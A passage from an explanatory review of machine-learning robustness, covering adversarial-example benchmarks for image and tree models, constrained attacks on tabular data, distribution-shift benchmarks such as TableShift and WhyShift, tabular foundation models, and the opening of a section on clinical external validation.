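| D | 0.3 | 0.5 | night | −0.6 | 0.15 |
| E | 0.7 | 0.3 | night | 0.4 | already wrong |

Clean accuracy is 80%. With ε = 0.1, pictures A, B and D are still classified correctly, so robust accuracy is 60%. With ε = 0.25, only B is, and robust accuracy falls to 20%. A robust accuracy figure therefore means very little unless ε and the distance measure are given.

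The example also shows why random noise is a poor substitute for a search. If a tester changes both pixels of picture A by 0.2 in random directions, only one of the four possible combinations causes an error. With more pixels, the harmful combination becomes extremely rare. In a picture of 784 equally weighted pixels, random changes of size ε mostly cancel out, so changing each pixel by ε in the worst direction moves the score 28 times as far as random changes typically do.

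### Errors that carry over between model classes

In an early direct comparison of neural networks and classical models, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016, *Transferability in Machine Learning*) tested whether changes that fool one model also fool others, a property known as transfer. They trained five models on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits: a deep neural network, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image.

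The researchers first tested whether images altered to fool one model also fooled others of the same kind. They split the training data into five separate sets of 10,000 images and trained one model of each kind on each set. For each of these 25 models, they altered 10,000 test images until the model misclassified nearly all of them, then showed the images to the other models of that kind. Logistic regression models misclassified more than 94% of the images aimed at one another, and neural networks at least 49%. Transfer was weaker within the other three kinds.

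To measure transfer between different kinds of model, the researchers trained one model of each of the five kinds on all 50,000 training images and added a sixth classifier that combined their votes. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the images aimed at logistic regression, and the decision tree 87.42%. Across all sources of altered images, error rates ranged from 47.20% to 89.29% for the decision tree, which did worst, and from 0.82% to 38.27% for the neural network, which did best. Voting gave limited protection, with error rates of up to 44.14%. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) attributes transfer to a large overlap between the changes that fool different models.

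Papernot and colleagues then tested two commercial services, from Amazon and Google, that trained classifiers on customers' data. Given the MNIST digits, each service produced a model with about 92% accuracy on unaltered images. The researchers used only the labels these models returned, although Amazon's service also offered confidence values. They trained a stand-in model with 800 queries, altered 10,000 images to fool it, and sent those images to the services. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of them and Google's 88.94%. According to its documentation, Amazon's service used logistic regression, which fits the high rate at which altered images transfer between models of that kind. After the researchers added altered images to Google's training data, the retrained model still misclassified 94.2% of a new batch.

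These rates are high partly because the changes were large. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, about ten times the limit now usual for colour photographs. The experiment still shows that hiding a model's internals gives little protection. It is weaker evidence about the companies' finished products, because the researchers supplied the task and the training data.

### Why a failed search proves little

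A formula gives the smallest harmful change for the two-pixel classifier, but no practical formula exists for a large neural network. Testers therefore have to search for harmful changes, and a search can miss errors. If a search finds errors for 40 of 100 pictures, robust accuracy is at most 60%, and a better search can only lower that figure.

The usual search, projected gradient descent, uses the gradient, which shows how a slight change in each pixel affects the model's loss, a measure of its error. The search repeatedly moves the picture a small step in the direction that raises the loss and trims any change that exceeds the limit. Croce and Hein identify a fixed step size as one of two common reasons the search fails, because it often leaves the search stuck at a mediocre result.

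The other is a model with extreme scores. If a network scores "horse" 200 higher than "deer", its only other option, it assigns "deer" a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer working at standard precision rounds to zero. The gradient then becomes zero too, so the search has no direction to follow. Dividing both scores by 100 raises the probability of "deer" to 12% without changing any of the network's answers. Croce and Hein did this to a published model that had appeared robust. The gradient was no longer zero, and the same search found far more errors.

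Many early defences looked strong for reasons like these. To make such mistakes less likely, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, which runs four different searches that need no tuning. Two are improved gradient searches that shorten their steps when progress stalls, and one of these uses a loss that extreme scores do not distort. The third uses gradients in a different way, and the fourth uses only the model's outputs. An input counts as robust only if none of the four searches makes the model misclassify it.

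Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For all but two, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the reduction was more than 10%. On 43 of the models, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under a standard gradient search and 48.53% under one of their new searches, with the same allowed changes to the input. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

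### What the RobustBench leaderboard shows

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to published image classifiers under fixed limits. On its main test, the attack may change each colour value in a CIFAR-10 photograph, stored as a number from 0 to 255, by up to 8. In April 2026 RobustBench listed an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The leading model had 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, compared with 87.14% and 44.04% for an influential defence from 2018. On RobustBench's harder test with CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of object, the leading model had 42.66% robust accuracy.

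Progress on the best CIFAR-10 models seems to have stalled, since *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed a 2024 model first in June 2026. AutoAttack remains the standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). However, to save computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used only a quarter of the test pictures and 40 search steps instead of 100. Fewer steps make the search weaker, so the paper's scores may be somewhat higher than the leaderboard's for the same models.

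Nearly all the leading models rely on adversarial training, in which developers search for harmful changes to pictures and teach the network to classify the altered pictures correctly. This usually lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 robust models with undefended ones. The last column below uses only the 90 models for which Bunzel found the clean accuracy of an undefended network with the same architecture.

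| Test and limit | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

Even AutoAttack scores can be too high, so RobustBench also lists the lowest robust accuracy that any reliable test has found. One entry added a new component to an existing defended network and seemed to raise its robust accuracy from 66.56% to 71.28%. When testers tried harmful changes found on the original network on the new one, its score fell to 64.20%, below the original's. Another model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, so Bunzel ranks it first for robustness, but a search adapted to its design lowered its score to 73.10%, and RobustBench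 ranks it second.

An attack gives an upper bound on robustness, and a proof can give a lower bound. For one small network on the leaderboard, a proof guarantees that at least 32.24% of the pictures are safe from every allowed change, while AutoAttack shows that at most 32.64% are. However, getting this guarantee meant accepting a clean accuracy of only 44.73%.

The highest achievable score may also be below 100%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), who developed the leading model, showed people the altered pictures that had fooled it. They estimate that people would get only about 90% of the whole altered test set right, because roughly a tenth of the pictures no longer fit their labels. An altered picture of a horse, for example, may no longer look like a horse. Errors on such pictures are not robustness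 failures, because a perturbation must preserve the correct answer. The human study was small, but if its estimate is right, the leading model is about 16 points below human performance, rather than the 26 points that separate it from 100%.

More computing power alone is unlikely to close that gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a curve to the results. The curve levels off near 90% robust accuracy. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips of the time.

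### Exact answers for decision trees

A gradient search doesn't work on a decision tree because the tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere. The tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so a slight change to the input usually has no effect unless it moves a feature across a threshold. RobustBench excludes classifiers with zero gradients because its standard search can't measure their robustness reliably, and that rule would exclude tree ensembles.

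The same thresholds make an exact calculation possible. Suppose a tree labels a picture "night" if x₁ is at most 0.5. Otherwise it labels the picture "night" if x₂ is at most 0.3, and "day" if not. Picture A, with x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.4, gets the label "day". Each of the tree's leaves, or final answers, covers a rectangular box of possible pictures. Picture A moves into the first "night" box if x₁ falls by 0.3, or into the second if x₂ falls by 0.1. The smallest harmful L∞ change is therefore exactly 0.1, half of what the linear classifier needed for the same picture. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that the time needed for this calculation on a single tree grows only in proportion to the tree's size.

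Ensembles are much harder because the prediction depends on the votes of all the trees. With 200 trees of ten leaves each, there are 10²⁰⁰ ways to choose one leaf per tree. Most of these are impossible, since no picture can have x₁ below 0.3 for one tree and above 0.5 for another. But Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

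Kantchelian and colleagues used a mixed-integer linear programming solver to find the smallest input change that alters a tree ensemble's prediction. Such a solver is a general tool for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices under a set of constraints. Here, each threshold test is a true-or-false choice, and the constraints keep those choices consistent, select one leaf in each tree and require the total vote to change. In their experiments, the solver took an acceptable time for the common kinds of ensemble.

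Chen and colleagues gave up some precision for speed. Their method merges the trees in small groups and adds up the worst result each group could produce, even if no single input could produce them all. It can therefore understate robustness but never overstate it. They applied it to an ensemble of 200 trees that had undergone adversarial training on MNIST, and found that at least 78% of the test digits were safe from any change of up to 0.2 per pixel. Each digit took 12.6 seconds, compared with about ten minutes for the exact solver.

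### Differences between models or between searches

Kantchelian and colleagues also measured the smallest harmful change for logistic regression, a support vector machine, a neural network and other models on a digit task. Tree ensembles were about as accurate as the rest but were the most brittle under every distance measure tested. Papernot and colleagues had earlier found that a decision tree was the most vulnerable of their classifiers. They could fool it by changing images by 1.05% on average, but used changes of 11.5% against most of the other models. A real weakness seems likely, since their method for trees did not look for the smallest change.

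Tree ensembles do not seem to be inherently vulnerable to worst-case inputs. Kantchelian and colleagues generated more than 11 million adversarial examples while training a tree ensemble and taught it to classify them correctly. The resulting model was the most robust in their comparison and lost no accuracy. The training method mattered more than the class of model, at least on this task.

Other reported differences come more from how the models were tested. The neural network was the hardest model to fool in the transfer experiment between model classes, but most of the altered images had been made to fool other models. The ordinary network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of zero when AutoAttack targets it directly. The data sets differ, but a network that resists images made to fool other models can still fail when attacked directly. Where images aimed at the tree failed to fool other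 models, the 1.05% change may simply have been too small.

Testers can also rank models wrongly if they test some more thoroughly than others. Finding the smallest change that makes a common type of neural network fail is NP-complete as well, so testers usually use a search that may miss it. If they use an exact solver for the trees and a weak search for the network, the network will look more robust than it is.

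A fair comparison would use the same data and the same allowed changes, and would report both a guaranteed minimum for robust accuracy and the maximum set by the strongest available attack. Suppose a proof guarantees a tree ensemble at least 60% robust accuracy and the best attack on a network leaves it with 50%. The ensemble is then more robust. If the attack leaves the network with 70%, the comparison is inconclusive, because a stronger attack might still reduce that figure to 40%. The headline results for different model classes rarely meet this standard. For example, the 78% for trees on MNIST and the 73.71% for a network on CIFAR-10 can't be ranked because they come from different images and different limits on the allowed changes.

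### Records that have to stay realistic

Classical models mostly work on tables of records, which can't be altered as freely as pictures. A pixel can take almost any value, but the features of a record depend on one another. For example, a web address can't be shorter than the host name it contains. Some features also can't be changed by the person the record describes, as when a lender fills in part of a loan application. A system that checks its inputs would reject a record that breaks such rules.

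*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested more than 200 deep-learning models for tables under these rules. Its attack combined a gradient search with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most promising records. Each altered record had to stay within an L2 distance of 0.5 and obey between 7 and 360 rules, depending on the data set. An invalid record counted as a failed attack.

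The robust scores cover only the records an attacker would want the model to misclassify, such as phishing addresses. The clean scores seem to cover the same records. The table gives the range of scores across five network designs.

| Task | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 95.1–97.8% | 0.0–95.3% | 0.2–97.1% |
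| Loan applications | 66.4–69.5% | 0.0–53.6% | 0.0–70.3% |
| Malware | 93.0–99.0% | 93.0–97.0% | 92.0–99.0% |
| Phishing addresses | 92.5–94.4% | 8.9–58.0% | 56.2–91.8% |
| Death in intensive care | 72.3–79.8% | 5.3–60.9% | 45.2–66.6% |

Clean accuracy is almost useless for predicting which of these models will withstand an attack. Without an attack, two designs caught about 95% and 96% of the botnet traffic, but under attack one still caught 95.3% and the other caught none. On loan applications, all five designs were within about three points of each other in accuracy on clean records, but their robust accuracy ranged from zero to 53.6%.

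Adversarial training usually helped, sometimes by a lot. One design's robust accuracy on loans rose from 7.9% to 70.3%, and its clean accuracy rose from 69.5% to 73.9%. But the training occasionally ruined a model, which explains the scores near zero in the last column. Some of the gains may also be less useful than they look. A model can improve its score on phishing addresses by labeling more addresses as phishing, so a buyer would also need to know its false alarm rate.

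Tests that ignored the rules gave misleading results. An unrestricted search has more changes to choose from, but it can produce impossible records, which the system would reject, and miss harmful ones that are possible. Among models with ordinary training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between robustness to unrestricted attacks and robustness to realistic ones. A developer who chose a model by the unrestricted test could easily pick one that is vulnerable to realistic attacks.

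Simonetto and colleagues call the malware models completely robust, but they also describe the malware data as the most challenging to attack, with 24,222 features and rules that each involve most of them. The models may be robust, or the search may have failed to find attacks that work. A proof, or a search designed for this kind of data, could show which is true.

The intensive-care result is also hard to interpret because it is not obvious who would disguise a dying patient's record as a survivor's. Simonetto and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked the available distance measures for tabular data against human judgment. The low scores show that the models are sensitive to small changes in a record, but some of those changes may have justified a different prediction.

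The benchmark also includes no attacks on the classical models that many banks and hospitals use. Its five network designs perform about as well on clean data as XGBoost, a popular tree ensemble, but Simonetto and colleagues did not compare them under attack. The solver of Kantchelian and colleagues accepts extra rules about which changes are possible, so researchers could make that comparison, at least for ensembles small enough to solve exactly.

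## Tabular models trained on one population and tested on another

Banks, schools and government agencies often train a model on records of one group of people and then use it on another. The new group may differ enough from the first that the model fails, even if nobody has tampered with the records. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compares 19 methods on 15 tasks, each with different populations for training and testing.

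### Three kinds of shift

A model for tables predicts a label y, such as whether a borrower will repay, from inputs x, such as age and income. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) classifies shifts by writing the joint distribution of inputs and labels in two equivalent ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y).

Under covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. A lender might get more young applicants, while applicants of a given age and income repay as often as before. Under label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. Defaults might become more common, while the people who default look like earlier defaulters. Under concept shift, also called Y|X-shift, P(y | x) changes, so applicants of the same age and income might become more or less likely to repay. Most real shifts are a mixture of these types.

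Label shift can lower a model's accuracy even if the model treats each kind of case exactly as before. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it recognises 90% of positive cases, and a specificity of 70%, meaning that it correctly clears 70% of negative ones. If π is the share of positive cases, then

accuracy = 0.9π + 0.7(1 − π).

When half the cases are positive, accuracy is 80%. When a tenth are positive, it falls to 0.09 + 0.63, or 72%, because the classifier is worse at negative cases and the population now contains more of them. If nine tenths were positive instead, accuracy would rise to 88%.

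The kinds of shift also overlap. Of the people the classifier flags, 75% are true positives (45 of every 60) in the population where half the cases are positive, but only 25% are (9 of every 36) in the population where a tenth are positive. Label shift therefore changes P(y | x) as well. A researcher who divides an accuracy drop between changes in P(x) and P(y | x) alone will count some of the effect of label shift as a change in the relation between inputs and label.

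### The tasks in TableShift

The table gives the accuracy drop for a boosted-tree model, a series of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. Gardner and colleagues used whichever of two popular programs, XGBoost or LightGBM, did better on validation data from the training population.

| What the model predicts | What separates the populations | Accuracy drop (points) |
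|---|---|---|
| Student's next answer is correct | School | 34.49 |
| Repayment of a home-equity loan | Outside estimate of credit risk | 22.58 |
| Public health insurance | Disability | 14.46 |
| Low completion rate at a college | Type of institution | 11.16 |
| Death in hospital, intensive-care patients | Type of insurance | 6.30 |
| Sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | 6.05 |
| Readmission of diabetic patients | Source of admission | 5.94 |
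| High blood lead in a child | Household poverty | 5.12 |
| Diabetes | Race | 4.48 |
| Hypertension | Body mass index | 4.36 |
| Length of stay in intensive care | Type of insurance | 3.39 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Region | 2.58 |
| Receipt of food stamps | Region | 2.39 |
| Unemployment | Education | 1.28 |
| Income of at least $56,000 | Region | 1.25 |

Many of the splits copy a known gap in how organisations collect data. The diabetes models are trained on white non-Hispanic respondents to a telephone survey and tested on all other respondents, because health studies have tended to recruit white participants. The insurance models are trained only on people without disabilities, as might happen if a survey was hard for disabled people to answer. The food stamp models are tested on people in a group of southern states absent from the training data, which imitates using a screening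 tool in new states with different rules. The voting task holds out the whole South for testing, much as a pollster might survey one region and predict turnout in another.

Within each task, though, both populations come from the same survey or database. A real move to another place often also changes how people record the data, so these splits may understate the difficulty. (Hospital risk scores, for example, have to cope with new equipment and record systems as well as new patients.)

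The size of the drops doesn't show how often a change of population hurts performance, because Gardner and colleagues kept a dataset only if well-tuned standard models showed a significant gap on it. Some of the small drops are also uncertain. The drop for voting, for example, has a standard error of 1.6 points.

### Clean and shifted accuracy across tasks

Across all tasks and methods, clean and shifted accuracy have a correlation of 0.81. Gardner and colleagues conclude that improving a model on familiar data will probably improve it on new data too. This resembles the accuracy-on-the-line pattern for photographs, but the evidence is weaker. The image studies fitted a separate line for each pair of datasets, whereas the 0.81 correlation pools 15 tasks, some of which are easier than others in both populations.

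Suppose two models score 90% and 92% on an easy task and fall to 85% and 83% on the new population. On a hard task, they score 70% and 72% and fall to 62% and 60%. The pooled correlation is strongly positive, yet on each task the model with the higher clean accuracy does worse after the shift. A lender therefore can't use the pooled correlation alone to predict whether the best of several loan models will remain the best on new applicants.

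### Methods designed for robustness

The 19 methods include three boosted-tree programs (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), a plain neural network and five networks designed for tables. The other ten are meant to increase robustness. Distributionally robust optimisation, for instance, trains a network for the worst case among populations close to the training data. Domain generalisation methods try to equalise a model's errors across several groups in the training data, in the hope that the model will be as accurate on a new group. Gardner and colleagues tried 100 settings for each method and chose the one most accurate on the original population, since a developer would normally have no labels for the new one.

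None of the methods consistently beat the boosted trees before or after the shift. Some robustness methods had smaller accuracy drops, but only because they were less accurate on average before the shift. Domain generalisation methods also need at least two groups in the training data, which only 10 of the 15 tasks provide.

The choice of datasets, if anything, put the trees at a disadvantage, because a task qualified only if standard models such as tuned trees lost accuracy on it. This makes the trees' strong results more convincing. Part of the neural networks' difficulty may come from how developers train them. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, trace some of the drop in performance on data that changes over time to how developers split it between training and validation.

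TableShift is less useful to organisations that rely on simple models, since its 19 methods do not include logistic regression. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) criticises it for concentrating on deep learning and general-purpose robustness methods. That focus leaves open how a model family's built-in assumptions affect its behaviour under shift. For example, nobody knows whether additive models, which add up a separate smooth curve for each input, generalise to new populations better than less interpretable models do.

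### Drops that follow the labels

Accuracy fell more on tasks where the share of positive cases changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7. The four tasks where this share changed most also had the largest drops in the table: student answers, home-equity loans, public insurance and college completion. Clean accuracy and the change in share together account for about 99% of the variance in shifted accuracy, but this figure is weaker evidence than it appears because it rests on only 15 values of the change, one per task.

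Much of this drop could come from models favouring the label that was most common in training. If 80% of the training cases are positive, a model that always answers "positive" is 80% accurate on that population but only 50% accurate on one where half the cases are positive. Real models do better, but training on unbalanced labels still tends to push uncertain cases towards the more common label. However, the methods designed for label shift did not remove the drop, and they often lowered accuracy in both populations. Evidently, knowing that the label proportions differ is not enough to correct a model when the direction of the difference isn't known in advance.

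Gardner and colleagues found no clear link between the size of the accuracy drop and either covariate shift or concept shift. A measure that uses more than label counts may predict the drop better. *TabMF* (2026) describes a network that condenses a whole dataset into a list of numbers, so that researchers can measure the distance between two populations. Across nine TableShift tasks, this distance had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the average accuracy drop. The best of the simpler distance measures reached 0.85, but nine tasks are too few to show that the network's measure is better.

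### WhyShift and the weaker line

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion about which shifts matter. Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses five datasets on income, house moves, health insurance, taxi rides and road accidents. They ran 22 methods with 200 settings each, and split every accuracy drop into the part due to covariate shift and the part due to a change in the relation between inputs and label.

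The division relies on the kinds of people who are common in both places. If a model trained in California does worse on Puerto Ricans whose recorded characteristics are also common in California, the relation between those characteristics and income must differ between the two places, since the inputs are familiar. Losses that arise because Puerto Rico has more people of a kind rare in California count as covariate shift.

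In most pairs of places where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, the main cause was a change in the relation between features and label. The share of such pairs is given as 80% in the paper's introduction and 87.2% in its results section. The table shows the seven pairs that Liu and colleagues examined most closely, and its last column gives the r² of a linear fit between clean and shifted accuracy.

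| Task and change | Accuracy drop (points) | Share due to changed relation | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| House moves, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
| Public insurance in New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
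| Income, mostly young to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

The linear relation between clean and shifted accuracy is strongest for the two pairs in which covariate shift dominates. One of these pairs is artificial, because Liu and colleagues found few natural shifts of this kind and so changed the proportions of younger and older Californians. A changed relation between features and labels can evidently break the link between clean and shifted accuracy, but its share of the accuracy drop doesn't determine how badly. Among the other five pairs, the taxi data has the largest share and the best linear fit, while the accident data has the smallest share and almost no linear relation.

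The ranking of methods also varied between pairs. Tree ensembles were competitive on the new population in six of the seven pairs, but their accuracy dropped about as much as other methods' did, so their good scores seem to come from higher accuracy on the original population. A later version of the study, retitled *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, reports that robust algorithms did no better than ordinary ones. The choice of underlying model and its settings mattered more than the range of shifts a method was designed to withstand.

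### How the choice of datasets produces the disagreement

TableShift and WhyShift both include a task that predicts income from the American Community Survey, a large census survey. In TableShift, the model is tested on New England after training on the rest of the country, including Puerto Rico, and accuracy drops by 1.25 points. In WhyShift, the model is tested on Puerto Rico after training only on California, and accuracy drops by 10.3 points. The income thresholds differ slightly ($56,000 in TableShift and $50,000 in WhyShift), but the main difference is surely that TableShift's training data covers many regions, and so a range of local economies.

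Liu and colleagues also chose their seven pairs to cover a wide range of changes in the relation between inputs and label, so such changes are bound to be prominent in the table above, though they may not be among all the pairs they tested. Gardner and colleagues looked for variety in subject and in size of drop, and many of their splits separate groups of people rather than places.

The relation may simply vary less between groups than between places. Liu and colleagues tested this on five older benchmark datasets by training a model on the largest demographic group, such as white men, and testing it on the smallest, such as non-white women. They calculated its relative regret, which is

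(error rate of this model on the new group ÷ lowest error rate a model trained on that group achieves) − 1.

If a model trained on one group has a 30% error rate on a second group, and a model made for the second group has a 20% error rate, the relative regret is 0.5. Relative regret was small in all five datasets, so a model trained on one group did nearly as well on the other as a model made for it. One of the five datasets uses the same telephone health survey as TableShift's diabetes and hypertension tasks.

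The two studies may also classify the same shift differently. WhyShift has no separate category for label shift, so a fall in the share of positive cases can appear in its results as a change in how inputs relate to the label. TableShift measures label shift directly, but its correlation, pooled across tasks, can hide a weak correlation within a single task. The results are therefore compatible. Clean accuracy is a useful guide when inputs relate to the label in the new population much as they do in the training data, but a poor one when a model moves from a single place to a very different one.

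When the relation changes, the table often lacks an important column. Liu and colleagues noticed that the income model's errors in Puerto Rico were concentrated among college-educated people in jobs such as management and teaching, where language skills probably affect pay. They added a column for English proficiency from the census survey, which cut the accuracy drop from 10.3 points to 2.1. None of the robustness methods they tested came close to that improvement. The same column made no significant difference when the model moved from California to South Dakota, so the remedy depends on knowing how the new place differs.

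### Tabular foundation models

Since these benchmarks appeared, tabular foundation models such as TabPFN have overtaken boosted trees on many ordinary tests. Such a model is trained once, on millions of artificial datasets. For a new problem, a developer gives it labelled rows as examples and the rows to classify, and it returns predictions without further training.

This design has a built-in weakness under shift. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) explain in *When to Trust a PFN* that the artificial training problems draw the labelled examples and the new rows from the same process, so the model learns to predict as if there were no shift. A special version of TabPFN trains on artificial data that drifts over time, but it did not close the gap on their 14 datasets, and it lowered scores on shifted data by 1.4 points on average. Three of the datasets where scores fell were image collections,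 for which the model's designers had presumably not prepared it.

*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on nine datasets from TableShift and WhyShift, and found that TabPFN v2 did not beat boosted trees. Across four performance measures, the mean rank was 2.00 for CatBoost, 2.25 for XGBoost and 4.25 for TabPFN v2, which tied with two other neural networks. TabPFN v2 performed closer to XGBoost under covariate shift than under concept shift. The comparison used only datasets with all-numerical columns, and at most 50,000 rows of each.

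Newer versions also lose performance. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including TabPFN v3 and Google's TabFM, on three TableShift tasks. It measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. ROC-AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 on the new populations, with the largest loss on the childhood lead task. Within each task, models that did better on the original population still tended to do better on the new one, which TableShift's pooled correlation could not show.

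Pure label shift leaves ROC-AUC unchanged, because the measure compares positive cases with negative ones regardless of how common each is. This may be why the models here lost only a moderate amount of ROC-AUC on the home-equity loans, where a boosted tree lost 22.58 points of accuracy. The models could still rank borrowers fairly well even if a fixed cut-off between "will repay" and "won't" no longer suited the new population. Loza and colleagues didn't test boosted trees, so their study can't show whether the latest models now match them.

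*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tested TabPFN-3.5 on data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. Within a state, accuracy averaged 79.8% overall and 67.1% for the worst-off group. Moving the model to another state reduced these figures to 78.3% and 64.3%. Both drops were under three points, smaller than the nearly 13-point gap between the worst-off group and the overall average within a state.

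Nguyen and colleagues designed an alarm that needs no labels from the new population, since a user may not have any. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its original predictions on the new rows while staying correct on some labelled rows from the original population. These aims conflict when the new rows resemble the old ones, so if the model can easily achieve both, the new rows are probably different. The method has a proven limit on false alarms when its settings are fixed, but in the main published comparison one setting was chosen using data known to be shifted, so the guarantee doesn't cover that comparison.

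### Missing columns

A model may also lose some of its inputs, for instance when a sensor breaks or a new office doesn't ask the same questions. In *TabFSBench*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) removed columns from the test data of 12 datasets and filled the gaps with each column's average or most common value in the training data. Some drop in performance is unavoidable because information is missing, but models trained without those columns from the start did better, so part of the drop is a robustness failure.

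The table gives average accuracy on the yes-or-no tasks, from the same group's study of TabPFN v2.

| Model | All columns | 40% of columns missing | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 84.2% | 62.4% | 21.8 |
| CatBoost | 86.9% | 76.4% | 10.5 |
| TabPFN v2 | 85.2% | 72.5% | 12.7 |
| Plain neural network | 80.5% | 74.3% | 6.2 |

The plain network has the smallest drop, but CatBoost still gives the most correct answers. CatBoost and XGBoost differ so much that "boosted trees" is too broad a label here. The study describes TabPFN v2 as especially vulnerable to missing columns, which is hard to reconcile with XGBoost's larger losses.

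Losses tended to be larger when the missing columns were more closely related to the label, with a correlation of 0.74. Two language models adapted to tables, TabLLM and UniPredict, lost only about 4 points with 40% of the columns missing. They had the best average ranks in the benchmark, 3.3 and 2.9, against 4.8 for CatBoost. However, they can handle only classification. CatBoost's average rank on classification tasks works out at about 6.2, so their lead on those tasks is larger than in the published averages.

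The language models' lead when some columns are missing may come partly from better default answers, so it does not necessarily show that they make better use of the remaining columns. When every column is missing, a model cannot tell cases apart, and its accuracy depends entirely on its default answer. In that setting, TabLLM lost 8 points on the yes-or-no tasks and XGBoost lost 37.5. The language models may also have seen the datasets in training, since the datasets are public and include well-known ones such as Iris, a small table of flower measurements.

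### Language-model embeddings

A language model can also supply inputs for a simpler model. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote each table row as sentences of the form "The [feature name] is [value]". A language model turned the text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning, and a small neural network made predictions from it. They hoped the language model's general knowledge about occupations or education would help where a table lacks an important column.

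The evaluation covered 7,650 pairs of US states, using census data on income, house moves and public insurance. The main measure counts only pairs on which the best method beat the runner-up by more than one percentage point. The embeddings came first in 85% of these pairs for income, 78% for house moves and 45% for public insurance. After further training on 32 labelled people from the new state, the figures rose to 86%, 86% and 56%.

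This result is the strongest challenge to boosted trees under shift, but it does not show that embeddings are better in general. The measure counts only pairs with a clear winner. If 100 of 1,000 pairs had one and embeddings won 85 of them, the measure would be 85%, even though the choice of method hardly mattered for the other 900. Zeng and colleagues conclude that embeddings without further training do not consistently outperform tree ensembles. Even the version without further training used labelled data from 32 people in the new state to choose its settings, which TableShift's rules would not allow.

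The extra training helped most where the shift was worst. For public insurance, it raised performance by 1.2 points on average and by 5.4 points on the 500 hardest pairs. An agency that can collect a few dozen labelled cases before using a model in a new state may gain more from that than from switching methods. The trees used only the original columns because they are slow to train on thousands of inputs, so it is unknown how well they would do with the embeddings. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) notes that the results also rest on a single language model.

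Using a language model to make the predictions directly brings a different risk. *Robustness is Important* (2025) found that language models asked to learn from a table changed their predictions after alterations irrelevant to the task. Standard methods for tables are largely immune to such alterations, but TabPFN, which the study also tested, is only partly immune.

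## Clinical risk models tested outside the hospitals that built them

Medical researchers have long used external validation to test whether a model works on a new population. They apply a published model, with its formula unchanged, to patients from another hospital, country or period. The model is typically a regression that uses a few measurements to estimate the probability of an event such as a heart attack. Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, report that about 60% of published models have had no external validation.

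### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the ROC-AUC used in the tabular studies, which medical researchers call the AUC or the C-statistic. Suppose two patients with predicted risks of 30% and 10% had heart attacks, and three with predicted risks of 20%, 5% and 5% did not. Pairing each patient who had a heart attack with each who did not gives six pairs. In five of them, the patient who had the heart attack has the higher predicted risk, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

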